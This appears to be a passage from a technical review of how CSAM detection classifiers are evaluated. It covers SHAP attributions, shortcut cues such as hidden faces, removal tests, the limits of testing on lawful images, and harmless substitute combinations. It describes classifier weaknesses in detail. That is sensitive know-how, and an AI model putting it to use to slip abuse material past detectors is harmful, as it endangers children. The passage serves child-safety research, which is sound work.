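In an invented example with two features, a classifier's average output is 0.40. For one picture, knowing only the nudity feature raises the output to 0.80, knowing only the age feature raises it to 0.50, and knowing both raises it to 0.95.

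| Order | Nudity adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity first | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Age first | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| **SHAP value (average)** | **0.425** | **0.125** |

The two values add up to 0.55, exactly the distance from 0.40 to 0.95.

Ernesto and colleagues combined the values of all the features from each proxy model and averaged them over many pictures. The next table shows these cross-validation averages alongside the balanced accuracy that each model's features achieved alone on the validation pictures. One of the two scene models was trained on a large public collection of places. The other is a few-shot model, which learns a new category from a handful of examples.

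| Proxy model | Alone, original | Alone, reduced | Mean SHAP, original | Mean SHAP, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 87.1% | 90.5% | 0.777 | 0.610 |
| Few-shot scene | 81.9% | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.221 |
| Age and gender | 59.4% | 52.1% | 0.082 | 0.115 |
| Objects | 83.6% | 82.9% | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| Pose | 82.7% | 82.3% | 0.065 | 0.028 |
| Places scene | 77.8% | 75.3% | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| Skin tone | 52.2% | 50.2% | 0.000 | 0.005 |

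Nudity accounts for about 73% of the total on the original features and 59% on the reduced ones. Age and gender together account for 8% and 11%, respectively.

Age matters for recognising CSAM, even though the age and gender features alone reach only 52% to 59% on RCPD, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A program that could tell without error which pictures show a child would reach about 85%. The features evidently pass on very little usable information about age. The model that produced them had distinguished children from adults with 94% accuracy in earlier tests, according to Laranjeira and colleagues' 2022 study, so much of that information seems to be lost. Pictures without a visible face are one cause. Another may be that XGBoost had to find a pattern in 4,096 numbers per face with fewer than 2,000 training pictures.

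### What SHAP cannot show about cause

SHAP shows how the XGBoost classifier's output causally depends on the numbers it receives, but it can't trace those numbers back to something in the photograph. The nudity features separate people by gender and, according to the police expert, also put cartoons and advertisements in their own cluster. The 0.777 for nudity may therefore partly reflect gender or picture style.

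A low SHAP value doesn't mean that a model's features contain little information. The object features reach 83.6% alone but have a mean SHAP value of 0.061. The nudity features probably contain much of the same information, such as whether anyone is in the picture, and decision trees can use one set of features and make little use of the other.

Which source the trees use can depend on technical details. In a second set of results, from the classifier trained for the fixed test set, age and gender had a mean SHAP value of 0.044 with the original features and 0.205 with the reduced ones. The pictures and the age model were the same, so the almost fivefold rise in apparent importance came from the compression. A single SHAP value for age therefore partly reflects how the features were compressed, as well as the weight the classifier gives to age.

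### Girls in swimwear

The police expert also looked at the features on two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE and UMAP, which place pictures with similar features close together. The expert's version showed the pictures themselves and could not leave the police, so the researchers received a version with coloured dots instead.

On the map of nudity features, girls in swimwear lay closer to adult pornography than boys did, which Ernesto and colleagues call concerning. This fits with the audit in which one general filter wrongly flagged women 28 times as often as men, and it may have a similar cause if the nudity model learned from pornography that mostly shows women.

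The map doesn't show the XGBoost classifier's scores, and the classifier might still use other features to classify all of these pictures of girls as harmless. The police could check by comparing the share of false alarms among RCPD's harmless pictures of girls in swimwear with the share among those of boys. If the share was higher for girls, the bathrobe edits described earlier, made with adult women and men, could test whether the swimwear causes the difference.

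### How a missing face becomes a cue

The expert found three clusters on a map that combined the features of all seven models. One contained CSAM and other pictures whose faces were easy to see. Another contained only pictures without people, none of them CSAM. The third, mentioned earlier, was mostly CSAM, and faces in its pictures were absent or hard to detect.

The third cluster probably comes from the zeros that the system fills in when it detects no face. It sets all 4,096 age and gender features and the single skin tone value to zero, so these values are the same in every such picture, whatever the person's age.

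The same zeros can be evidence for or against CSAM, depending on the other features. Suppose that, among the RCPD pictures that show people without a detectable face, 170 are CSAM and 20 are harmless. These numbers are invented, although Laranjeira and colleagues report more than 170 pictures of children whose faces aren't visible. The 508 pictures without people also have zeros.

| Pictures with zeros for age | CSAM | Not CSAM | Share that is CSAM |
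|---|---|---|---|
| All | 170 | 528 | 24% |
| Only those with a person | 170 | 20 | 89% |

The zeros alone suggest that a picture is harmless, but they become strong evidence of CSAM once the pose or object features reveal a person. SHAP would attribute this effect to the age and gender model, although the model never estimated anyone's age. Some of the 0.082 or 0.115 may therefore come from missing faces.

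An earlier test without any abuse images supports the technical explanation. Ernesto, Avila and colleagues ran a first version of the system on lawful photographs of disasters in *Proxy Tasks Ensemble for Explainable Inference in Sensitive Data*. Pictures with recognisable faces formed a cluster there too, which the team attributed to the features that depend on faces. The split between pictures with and without faces therefore comes from the design of the system. In RCPD, most of the pictures of people without recognisable faces also happen to be CSAM.

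In seized material, a hidden face may be a real sign of abuse, and an investigator might give it some weight. It is a poor sign for a classifier that screens family albums, which are full of innocent photographs of feet, backs and hands. Adding many such photographs to the training set would weaken the classifier's association between hidden faces and abuse. Estimating age from the whole body, an option Gutfeter and colleagues mention, would be a better remedy because the classifier would still have information about age when the face is hidden.

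### Earlier tests

Research on abuse images held by the police has moved slowly, and some papers that appear to use such images don't. Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020) used none in *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection*. They ran an adult pornography filter, intended as one module of a European police tool, on 6,000 pictures from a public database, half of them pornographic. They were mainly interested in its speed on different computers. The filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall with equal weight, was 0.73 for detecting adult pornography, or 0.74 after they had shrunk the pictures to a quarter of their size.

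Laranjeira and colleagues used RCPD in 2022 to study the pictures, not a CSAM classifier. For each pair of attributes, such as "bedroom" and "CSAM", they compared how often the two occurred together with how often they would by chance. They found the links with residential scenes and teddy bears mentioned earlier this way. The method shows which shortcuts a classifier could learn from a dataset, but not whether it learns them. The software that assigned the attributes also made some odd mistakes, such as labelling a number of the pictures "ice floe".

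In the Polish study of 2024, a hotline held the illegal pictures instead of the police. Gutfeter and colleagues ran their models on an isolated server and saw only summary results for these pictures. They also used an early version of their classifier to find and remove pictures with nearly identical features, which were often of the same people in different clothes or frames from one video. It is unclear from the description of the RCPD split whether repeated pictures were dealt with there. The Polish study's best accuracies, just over 90%, are for separating sexually explicit pictures from others, so they aren't comparable to the 90.0% for CSAM on RCPD.

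Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) turned the use of proxy tasks into a formal protocol in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*. The protocol is meant to minimize contact between models and abuse images while allowing for police forces' limited computers and staff. The few-shot scene model in the table above is theirs. Ernesto and colleagues quote its results on RCPD as 91.0% recall, 60.6% precision and 65.4% accuracy. These figures are consistent with a test set that is about half CSAM, on which the model would have wrongly flagged nearly 60% of the other images. Scene recognition thus seems to catch most CSAM but raise a great many false alarms, which makes it more useful as one input among several than as a classifier on its own.

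### Removal tests a custodian could run

Testing whether a classifier depends on a feature requires removing the feature and checking whether the output changes. Gutfeter and colleagues came close to this by cropping each picture to the people in it, using boxes drawn by the hotline's experts, and running the classifier on the crops. Accuracy fell only from 90.17% to 89.82%, so the classifier seems to need little of the background to identify sexual content in general.

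The test has gaps because the team designed it for another purpose. A box around a person lying down still contains much of the bed. The system also flagged a picture if any of its crops looked sexual, which makes flags more likely and could have offset a loss elsewhere. Finally, accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual decisions change in both directions, as happened with the brightened celebrity photographs described earlier. The change in each picture's score would have shown whether that happened here.

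With the system by Ernesto and colleagues, the police could run most removal tests on the stored features, without editing or even opening a picture:

| Question | What the police change | Sign that the classifier relies on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Does apparent age matter? | In each CSAM picture's features, replace the age and gender numbers with those from a lawful portrait of an adult | The CSAM score falls |
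| Is a missing face a cue? | In harmless pictures with a visible face, replace the age and gender numbers with zeros | The CSAM score rises |
| Does the type of room matter? | In harmless pictures of people, replace the scene numbers with those from an empty bedroom | The CSAM score rises |
| Does the background matter in any other way? | Grey out everything outside the boxes around people and compute all the features again | Scores change in either direction |

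Each change needs a control. In the first test, the police can swap the age and gender numbers among the CSAM pictures, which disturbs the features in a similar way but leaves a child's numbers in place. For the room, they can insert the scene numbers of a different room of the original type. The difference between the two versions is again a paired score change. Only the last test alters pixels, so only a custodian with legal authority to edit such pictures could run it, and the altered copies would have to stay on its servers.

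The first three tests change one proxy model's numbers and leave the rest unchanged. This is also their weakness, because the nudity features may contain traces of age or of the room that remain when another model's numbers are replaced. Even if replacing the age numbers hardly changes the score, the classifier might still recognise children through the nudity or pose features.

Retraining without a proxy model shows whether the remaining models can make up for its loss, but not whether the existing classifier uses it. This would be worth knowing for the nudity model, because if the other six models together came close to 90%, a classifier could score highly on RCPD without it. Ernesto and colleagues must have the six-model score for the validation pictures, since they tried all 127 combinations, but they published only the five best.

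The police could also run the classifier on the lawful edited pictures described in earlier sections. A tester would send pairs of clothed portraits with swapped faces, or pairs of pictures of adults in swimsuits and bathrobes, and the police would return the average score change for each kind of edit. The tester has to send the pictures to the police because the published code and proxy models can't produce a CSAM score without the restricted XGBoost classifier.

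Caetano and colleagues have released scene graphs and skeletons for the 1,630 RCPD pictures that show people, giving researchers without a police partner a partial substitute for the images. A scene graph lists the objects in a picture and how they relate, such as "woman, holding, cup", and a skeleton records the position of the joints. The scene graphs use a vocabulary taken from ordinary photographs, with no terms specific to abuse. Both kinds of data helped a classifier recognise CSAM, and using them together worked better than using either alone.

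Anyone can delete every bed from these graphs, classify them again and see what changes, without asking the police for time. The graphs still contain some information about nudity, because the relation "wearing" is much rarer in the CSAM pictures. The result would apply only to a classifier that takes graphs as input. It could identify a shortcut that RCPD makes available, but the police would still have to test whether an image classifier uses it.

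## Why results on lawful images may not carry over to illegal ones

An ideal child-safety classifier gives every lawful image a low score, edited or not. Lawful edits can therefore reveal false alarms and small changes in the score, but they cannot show how the classifier responds to an apparent minor together with sexual content, a combination missing from the lawful test images. A program that returned zero for every image would detect nothing, yet it would raise no false alarms in any lawful test.

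### Two models with the same scores on every lawful picture

The problem remains even if a classifier visibly reacts to both concepts. Let *a* be 1 if a picture shows an apparent minor and 0 if it doesn't, and let *s* be 1 or 0 for sexual content in the same way. Two invented models compute these log-odds:

- Model A: −8 + 3*a* + 3*s* + 6*as*
- Model B: −8 + 3*a* + 3*s*

Log-odds of *L* correspond to a score of 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)).

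| Picture | Log-odds, A | Log-odds, B | Score, A | Score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed adult | −8 | −8 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Clothed child | −5 | −5 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Adult pornography | −5 | −5 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Missing combination | 4 | −2 | 98% | 12% |

The product *as* is zero unless both concepts are present, so model A's extra term is zero in every lawful row. Any result calculated from lawful scores, such as a paired score change or a false-alarm rate, is therefore the same for both models, however many lawful pictures a tester uses. But at a threshold of 50%, model A flags every picture in the last row and model B flags none.

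The three lawful rows determine three of model A's four numbers, but the fourth, the 6, could be any number *k*. The log-odds in the last row would then be −2 + *k*, so with *k* = −6 the model would give an abuse image the same score as a clothed adult.

Assuming that the two effects add up, so that *k* is zero, would give the right answer for model B but a badly wrong one for model A. The assumption is also strange for a competent classifier, which is meant to recognise the combination as more than the sum of its parts.

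### Checking age and sexual content separately

The best reply to this argument is to split the task. If one model estimates age, another judges sexual content and a known rule combines their outputs, the tester no longer has to guess *k* and can check each model on lawful pictures. But each model may behave differently when both concepts are present, so good results on the separate models may not predict good results on the whole system.

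*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the age part. It compares more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children, using the 10,000 labelled pictures from Conceptual Captions described earlier and 2,000 from LAION-Face, a web collection limited to pictures in which software had found a face. The table shows the method that found the most children for each kind of input.

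| Collection | Input | Child pictures found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Conceptual Captions | Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Conceptual Captions | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption only | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Picture only | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The highest figure, about 94%, is the one Koltermann (2026) reports for the German research centre CISPA in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, which leaves out that the method wrongly flagged 35% of other pictures. The figure also depends on captions. The method that reached it combines a model that reads the picture and its caption with a list of 556 child-related terms. It matches these terms even inside longer words, so a caption about a "celebration"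 can count as a mention of a "brat". For a classifier that sees only pixels, 88% is the fairer comparison.

A face-based classifier's detection rate would not carry over to material in which faces are more often hidden or small. In the test by Kireev and colleagues, Amazon's face-based service found 64.1% of the child pictures, or about 76% of those in which it detected a face. It counts a picture without a detected face as having no child. If 40% of the child pictures in another collection had no detectable face, and nothing else changed, the overall rate would fall to 0.6 × 76%, or about 46%. A more cautious age threshold can't recover pictures in which no face is detected. At the most cautious setting, the service found 84.5% of the child pictures but also flagged 72.1% of the pictures without children.

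Amazon's service found 86.1% of the children in LAION-Face, a higher share than in RCPD. The two collections differ in other ways, but much of the gap is probably because LAION-Face pictures were chosen for having faces. Many of RCPD's pictures of children show no face, so testing an age model on clothed portraits would overstate how well it works on material like RCPD's.

The sexual-content part has a different weakness. Suppose its developers trained it on adult pornography and everyday photographs, including photographs of children. Every child in the training set is then in the harmless class, so looking like a child perfectly predicts that a picture is harmless. A model that learned this shortcut would score well on every lawful test, because lawful pictures of children are harmless. The shortcut could cause failures only on sexual images of children, which are missing from both the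 training set and the lawful tests.

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of failure on harmless material. One of their datasets shows waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds, which makes four combinations. They removed one combination from the training pictures but kept it in the test, and repeated this for each of the four. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination the classifier handles worst.

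| Dataset and method | All combinations in training | One combination missing |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary training | 62.3% | 43.0% |
| Birds, method designed for missing combinations | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| Celebrity faces, ordinary training | 52.0% | 39.0% |
| Celebrity faces, method designed for missing combinations | 89.0% | 81.8% |

Ordinary training already did badly on rare combinations, and it did worse when a combination was missing from the training data. The special method lost about seven points on both datasets, which suggests that developers who can't train on CSAM could reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

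### When three combinations are enough

Mahajan and colleagues also proved that a developer can sometimes work out the fourth combination from the other three. Write *p*(*x* | child, sexual) for the probability of finding a particular picture *x* among pictures of the missing combination. If age and sexual content each contribute a separate term to the logarithm of that probability, then

log *p*(*x* | child, sexual) = log *p*(*x* | child, not sexual) + log *p*(*x* | adult, sexual) − log *p*(*x* | adult, not sexual) + a constant

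All three probabilities on the right are for images that can be lawful to hold. The method therefore trains a classifier on these three available groups, then corrects it for the group missing from its training data.

The condition fails if pictures of the combination have features of their own, such as more hidden faces than either everyday pictures of children or adult pornography. Nobody can check whether it holds without the fourth group. The condition also limits only the pictures, not what a finished classifier computes from them. Even if the pictures met it, a vendor could still be selling model A or model B, so the theorem is more useful for building a classifier than for testing someone else's.

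### What continuous scores add

Continuous scores give a tester more information than decisions. At a threshold of 50%, models A and B clear every lawful picture, so a tester who sees only decisions would learn nothing about either concept. A tester who sees the scores would at least learn that both models react to age, because they give a clothed child about 20 times the odds they give a clothed adult.

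A classifier can use age even when lawful tests show no age effect. A third invented model, with log-odds of −8 + 3*s* + 9*as*, gives clothed children and clothed adults the same score, but it scores adult pornography at 0.67% and the missing combination at 98%, a difference due entirely to age. An age effect on lawful pictures is therefore evidence that the classifier uses age, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

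The service also has to return scores precise enough to show small differences. The lawful scores in the first table would be 0.00, 0.01 and 0.01 if rounded to two decimal places. Hive's sample responses include enough digits to measure differences of this size, but a service that returns only "flagged" or "not flagged" doesn't show them.

A developer or auditor with access to the network can tell the two models apart without an illegal picture if age and sexual content are continuous quantities inside the network. The slope of the log-odds in the direction of sexual content is then 3 + 6*a* for model A and 3 for model B. For a picture of a clothed child (*a* = 1), the slopes are 9 and 3. A TCAV score would miss this difference because it ignores the size of the slope. Even the full slope may not predict how the network behaves once its activations resemble those of a real abuse image.

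### A child wearing glasses

Since nobody outside a few institutions can test the missing combination, some researchers test a harmless one instead. Creţu and colleagues wanted to know whether removing pictures of children from image generators' training data would stop them from producing CSAM. The researchers could not lawfully or ethically try to produce any, so they tried to generate images of a child wearing glasses instead.

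The substitute keeps "child" and replaces "sexually explicit conduct" with "wearing glasses". Like the original, it combines two concepts that a model can learn from separate pictures. Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether others see them as a child. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the legal and ethical limits of child-safety research, use a simpler pair, blonde hair and eyeglasses. Hair colour probably affects apparent age much less, so this pair reproduces the combination without one concept changing how the other is perceived.

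The classifier that Liu and colleagues tested gave higher age estimates to people wearing glasses. Nudity might lower an age estimate or not affect it at all. If a classifier has trouble with children in glasses, the problem may therefore be specific to glasses and a poor guide to how it handles abuse images.

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute is simpler than CSAM. Nearly everything about it is easier to see, since the pictures contain faces and any visible bodies are clothed. They also say they cannot confirm that results for glasses carry over, because that would require the material they were avoiding. In Koltermann's article, Creţu calls for better substitutes.

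Results may differ for other combinations of features. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested many models on artificial images after leaving some combinations out of training. Almost none of the models could handle new combinations of shape and size, on any dataset that varied both, though other pairs of features were easier. The combination of age and sexual content could be easy or hard for a classifier.

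### What a substitute can establish

A substitute is most useful for testing the tests. Unlike the real task, it lets a researcher look at all four combinations, so the researcher can find out whether results on three of them predict the fourth:

1. Collect pictures of adults and children with and without glasses, with the consent that pictures of children require.
2. Train twenty classifiers of the same design to flag only children with glasses, varying the random starting point and the mix of training pictures.
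3. Put the pictures of children with glasses aside, and run paired edits and audits on the other three groups.
4. Use those results to predict which classifiers will catch the most children with glasses.
5. Bring back the fourth group and compare the predictions with what the classifiers do.

If the predictions were no better than guesses, nobody should expect similar tests to show how well a CSAM classifier of that design detects abuse images. Good predictions would be initial evidence that the tests work, but only for one design and one pair of concepts. Leaving the fourth group out of training as well would show how well the design works when its developers have no access to CSAM.

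None of this would establish how a particular deployed model behaves, because *k* depends on the trained weights, and two models with the same design can have very different weights. *Complexity Induction* (2026) shows how much can depend on the random starting point alone. It describes a small network trained to name combinations of colour and shape, with two combinations left out of training. With ordinary labels, the network was over 99% accurate on the 10 combinations it had seen but never recognised the missing two, because each combination was a separate answer and training never rewarded those two. After a change to the training labels, it recognised the missing combinations, red circles and yellow triangles, 70.8% and 56.7% of the time respectively, on average over 80 runs. Individual runs ranged from below 10% to above 90%, although only the starting point differed.

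Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, treat the question as unsolved. They discuss tools that detect image generators specialised for abuse. Researchers also have to test these tools on substitutes, such as adult nudity. They warn that a model may represent the real material differently from its substitute, and that researchers may then overstate their results. They propose that authorised organisations repeat the same procedures on real data under the British testing defence. That defence is not yet in operation and probably doesn't cover tests of CSAM classifiers.

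For classifiers, the comparison would have to come from hotlines and the police. Kale and colleagues, who mainly describe American law, explain that both can train detectors on CSAM, while developers generally can't. Hotlines can also give other institutions limited, secure access for building detection tools. But police forces may lack the money or technical staff, and no standard set of CSAM exists for evaluation. A single recall figure from a hotline or police force would be better evidence about the last row of the first table than any number of edits to lawful images.

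### How test pictures differ from seized ones

Even if a tester knew *k*, the results could mislead, because the test images differ from those the classifier is meant to find.

A control edit may not fully remove the effect of editing traces if the classifier treats them as a sign of CSAM, which is becoming more plausible. According to Kale and colleagues, NCMEC received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024. If a developer's abuse images include many generated ones and the harmless images are mostly camera photographs, the classifier can learn to use the traces to tell them apart.

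Suppose such traces add 2 to the log-odds of model B. On unedited pictures, changing an adult to a child raises the score from 0.03% to 0.67%, a difference of 0.64 percentage points. On edited pictures, the control scores 0.25% and the age edit 4.74%, a difference of 4.5 points. The difference is seven times too large even though the control and the age edit have the same traces. The age effect on the log-odds scale is 3 in both cases, which is a good reason to report that scale as well.

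Unedited lawful photographs have no editing traces, but they differ from abuse images in framing and quality. Public collections consist of pictures that someone chose to publish, and volunteers tend to donate their better photographs. Creţu and colleagues point out that abuse images may leave out the face so that nobody can identify the child. Such images may also be video stills, with the blur and compression of video. Collections of illegal material also differ from one another, because police seize some of it from suspects' devices, while the Polish hotline that worked with Gutfeter and colleagues gets its pictures mainly from reports by internet users.

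The hotline's labels also show that the missing combination covers several kinds of picture. The hotline divides CSAM into six categories, one of which is sexual activity in the presence of a minor. In that category, the child and the sexual content may be in different parts of the picture, so a model that judges one person at a time could miss the connection. An average score for "CSAM" can hide poor performance on one category.

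A custodian could help without showing anyone a picture, by publishing the share of its collection in which the face is missing, small or blurred. The tester would measure the detection rate *r* for each such group among lawful pictures, then weight the rates by the custodian's shares *q*:

expected rate = Σ *q* × *r*

The calculation for Amazon's service above is an example with two groups. Such a calculation corrects for measured differences, provided the detector works equally well on lawful and illegal pictures within each group. It can't correct for a response that appears only when age and sexual content occur together.

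### When the pixels do not settle the legal category

Some legal tests depend on facts outside the picture, but the first table assumes that a picture either is CSAM or isn't, and that the pixels show which. In the United States, a generated picture of an imaginary child may be illegal because it is obscene. To be obscene, it must appeal to prurient interest in the view of an average person applying community standards, be patently offensive, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues call this a contextual judgment that nobody can simply read off an image. Other rules depend on whether the picture shows an identifiable person, and existing guidance doesn't say how closely a generated face must resemble a real one.

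Where a picture circulates can also change its category. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) repeats an example from earlier research in which a family picture of a young child in a bikini ends up on pornographic websites. The paper counts this as exploitation material, a broader category than CSAM. The copies in the family album and on the website can be identical, so a classifier must give them the same score, even if a reviewer would want only one flagged.

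Sexual content is harder to define than apparent age, which is one reason Creţu and colleagues built their study around detecting children instead. The two annotators who labelled apparent age in the Conceptual Captions pictures agreed on nearly all of them.

Lawful pictures can also have concept scores between those in the table. Kale and colleagues mention children's medical images as a case in which the concepts are hard to separate. Suppose a model rates such a picture as *a* = 1 and *s* = 0.3. Model A gives it 9.1% and model B 1.6%, so borderline pictures could distinguish the two models after all. Testers should not collect intimate pictures of children for this purpose, but a hospital or hotline that already holds them lawfully could run the comparison. It would have to interpret the result carefully, because the model that catches abuse images gives the harmless picture a higher score,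 which looks like a fault.
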